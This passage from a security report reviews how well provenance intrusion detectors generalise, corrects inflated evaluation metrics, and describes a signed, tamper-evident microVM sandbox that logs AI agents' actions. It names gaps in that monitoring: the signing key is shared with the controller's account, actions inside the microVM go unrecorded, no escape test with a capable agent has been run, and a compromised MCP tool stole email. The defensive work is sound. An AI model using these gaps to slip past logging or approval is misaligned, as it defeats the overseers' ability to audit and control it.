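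*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five published provenance detectors on data from customers of two company security services. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.87 when they were trained and tested on an isolated Windows computer. It fell to 0.60 with training data from a real user's computer, and to 0.49, no better than guessing, with training data from a Linux server.

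The opposite swap raised the average on the Linux server, from 0.51 with the server's own training data to 0.64 with data from Windows. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the Windows data covered a wider range of activity. Whatever the cause, a defender can't assume that a baseline from one computer will work on another.

They also tested two real attacks, one of which had taken over more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. On one of these servers, four of the five detectors had AUROCs below 0.65. The best, NodLink, reached 0.92 and caught 86% of the malicious processes, but it also flagged 39,830 harmless ones. Those came from only 321 distinct programs, so grouping alerts by program would greatly shorten the list.

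In the other attack, the attacker had entered the computer before recording began, so the training data already contained malicious activity. NodLink still did well, with an AUROC of 0.94, because the malicious processes were rarer than normal ones. Training it on clean data from a different computer instead lowered its AUROC to 0.55.

On a computer whose user did something new every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless activity. These false alarms came from activities that were rare in or missing from the training data, and from familiar activities with new file names or addresses. Grouping similar processes and dismissing the common groups cut NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10%, but this could also dismiss a repetitive attack, such as the cryptocurrency attack.

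### Stricter scoring of the same detectors

Some of the high scores in earlier research came from how researchers counted. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined the code of nine provenance detectors and ran four of them. One, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 93.8% on a public dataset of staged attacks, but only seven of its 994 alarms were on nodes that its own list marked as malicious.

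The difference arises because ThreaTrace's scoring counts a malicious node as found if an alarm falls within two links of it, and ignores false alarms that close to an attack. One alarm can therefore count as finding many malicious nodes. With exact matching, 7 of 994 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.7%. The 93.8% therefore doesn't mean that 94 of every 100 alarms point to something malicious, though an alarm near an attack can still help an investigator.

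Four of the nine detectors also used the answers to the test when choosing a version of the model or a threshold. Moon and colleagues measured the effect on two of them, Velox and Orthrus, each on two computers. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds every attack with few false alarms. When they used the final version of each model instead of the one that did best on the test, the average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33. Velox's score fell from 0.76 to 0.42 on one computer. The better detector on each computer stayed the same, so the original tests were more reliable for ranking the two than for estimating their accuracy.

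The amount of harmless data also affects the number of false alarms. Some detectors set their threshold at the highest score among n harmless nodes. If new harmless nodes resemble the old ones, each has a 1 / (n + 1) chance of exceeding that threshold. In one example, shrinking the harmless sample raised the typical number of false alarms from 2 to 464 with the same model.

Moon and colleagues propose six requirements for future tests:

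- count only exact matches with a stated list of malicious items
- report results for fixed numbers of alerts
- repeat the training
- choose models and thresholds without the test answers
- train on earlier data than the test data
- publish the scores

Canale's study reports results for a fixed number of false alarms, repeats the main tests in ten simulated companies, and checks thresholds that were set in advance. The best detectors kept almost the same recall with those thresholds, but they raised more than ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven simulated companies used for that check.

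### Signed tool records

Combined logs are useful only if attackers have not changed them. *Tracekit Box* describes a microVM sandbox that makes changes to its logs detectable. A program on the host controls the microVM's exits. It asks a signer to approve each command sent into the sandbox, each outside connection and each file change before it takes effect. The agent cannot reach the signer, which records and cryptographically signs each decision. The signer also signs a record each time the host uses a stored secret on the agent's behalf.

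Each record contains a hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 41. The signer also signs a checkpoint, which summarises all the records so far in a single hash. At the end of a job, the user can export the records as one file, and anyone can check them without contacting the original computer.

If a log has no record of an event, a reader can't tell whether the event never happened or just wasn't recorded. The sandbox therefore refuses every new command and connection if the signer stops responding. If the sandbox loses an important record, it stops and logs the gap.

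The signatures are only as trustworthy as the signing key is secure. In the simplest set-up, which all the published examples use, the signer runs under the same user account as the sandbox's control program. The agent can't reach the key from inside the microVM, but other programs under that account could use it to sign false records. If the signer runs under its own account, only an administrator could do this. A witness on another machine can also countersign checkpoints, which would expose any later rewriting of the records.

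The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one that sent a secret in the wrong part of a request and one that tried to reach a forbidden address. A demonstration job produced 102 signed records, which the checking program verified. These tests were scripted, and nobody has yet reported testing the sandbox with a capable agent instructed to escape.

A valid signature proves that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the recorded action was harmless. If the altered postmark-mcp tool had run in this sandbox, the records would have valid signatures and show an approved connection to Postmark. By default, the sandbox does not read the contents of most encrypted connections. Even if the records included a signed copy of the stolen email, someone would still have to find it.

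Signed records also have gaps. In the staged theft, they would include the connection to the unfamiliar host, which the sandbox would hold until a person approved it, but not the opening of the credentials file, because that happens inside the microVM. The later login and the copying of the customer table would happen on other systems, so the defender would still need the cloud provider's logs.

The signed chain solves part of the clock problem because each record has a fixed position in its job, which keeps the order clear even if the computer's clock is wrong. But matching those records with the cloud logs still requires a shared identifier or accurate clocks.
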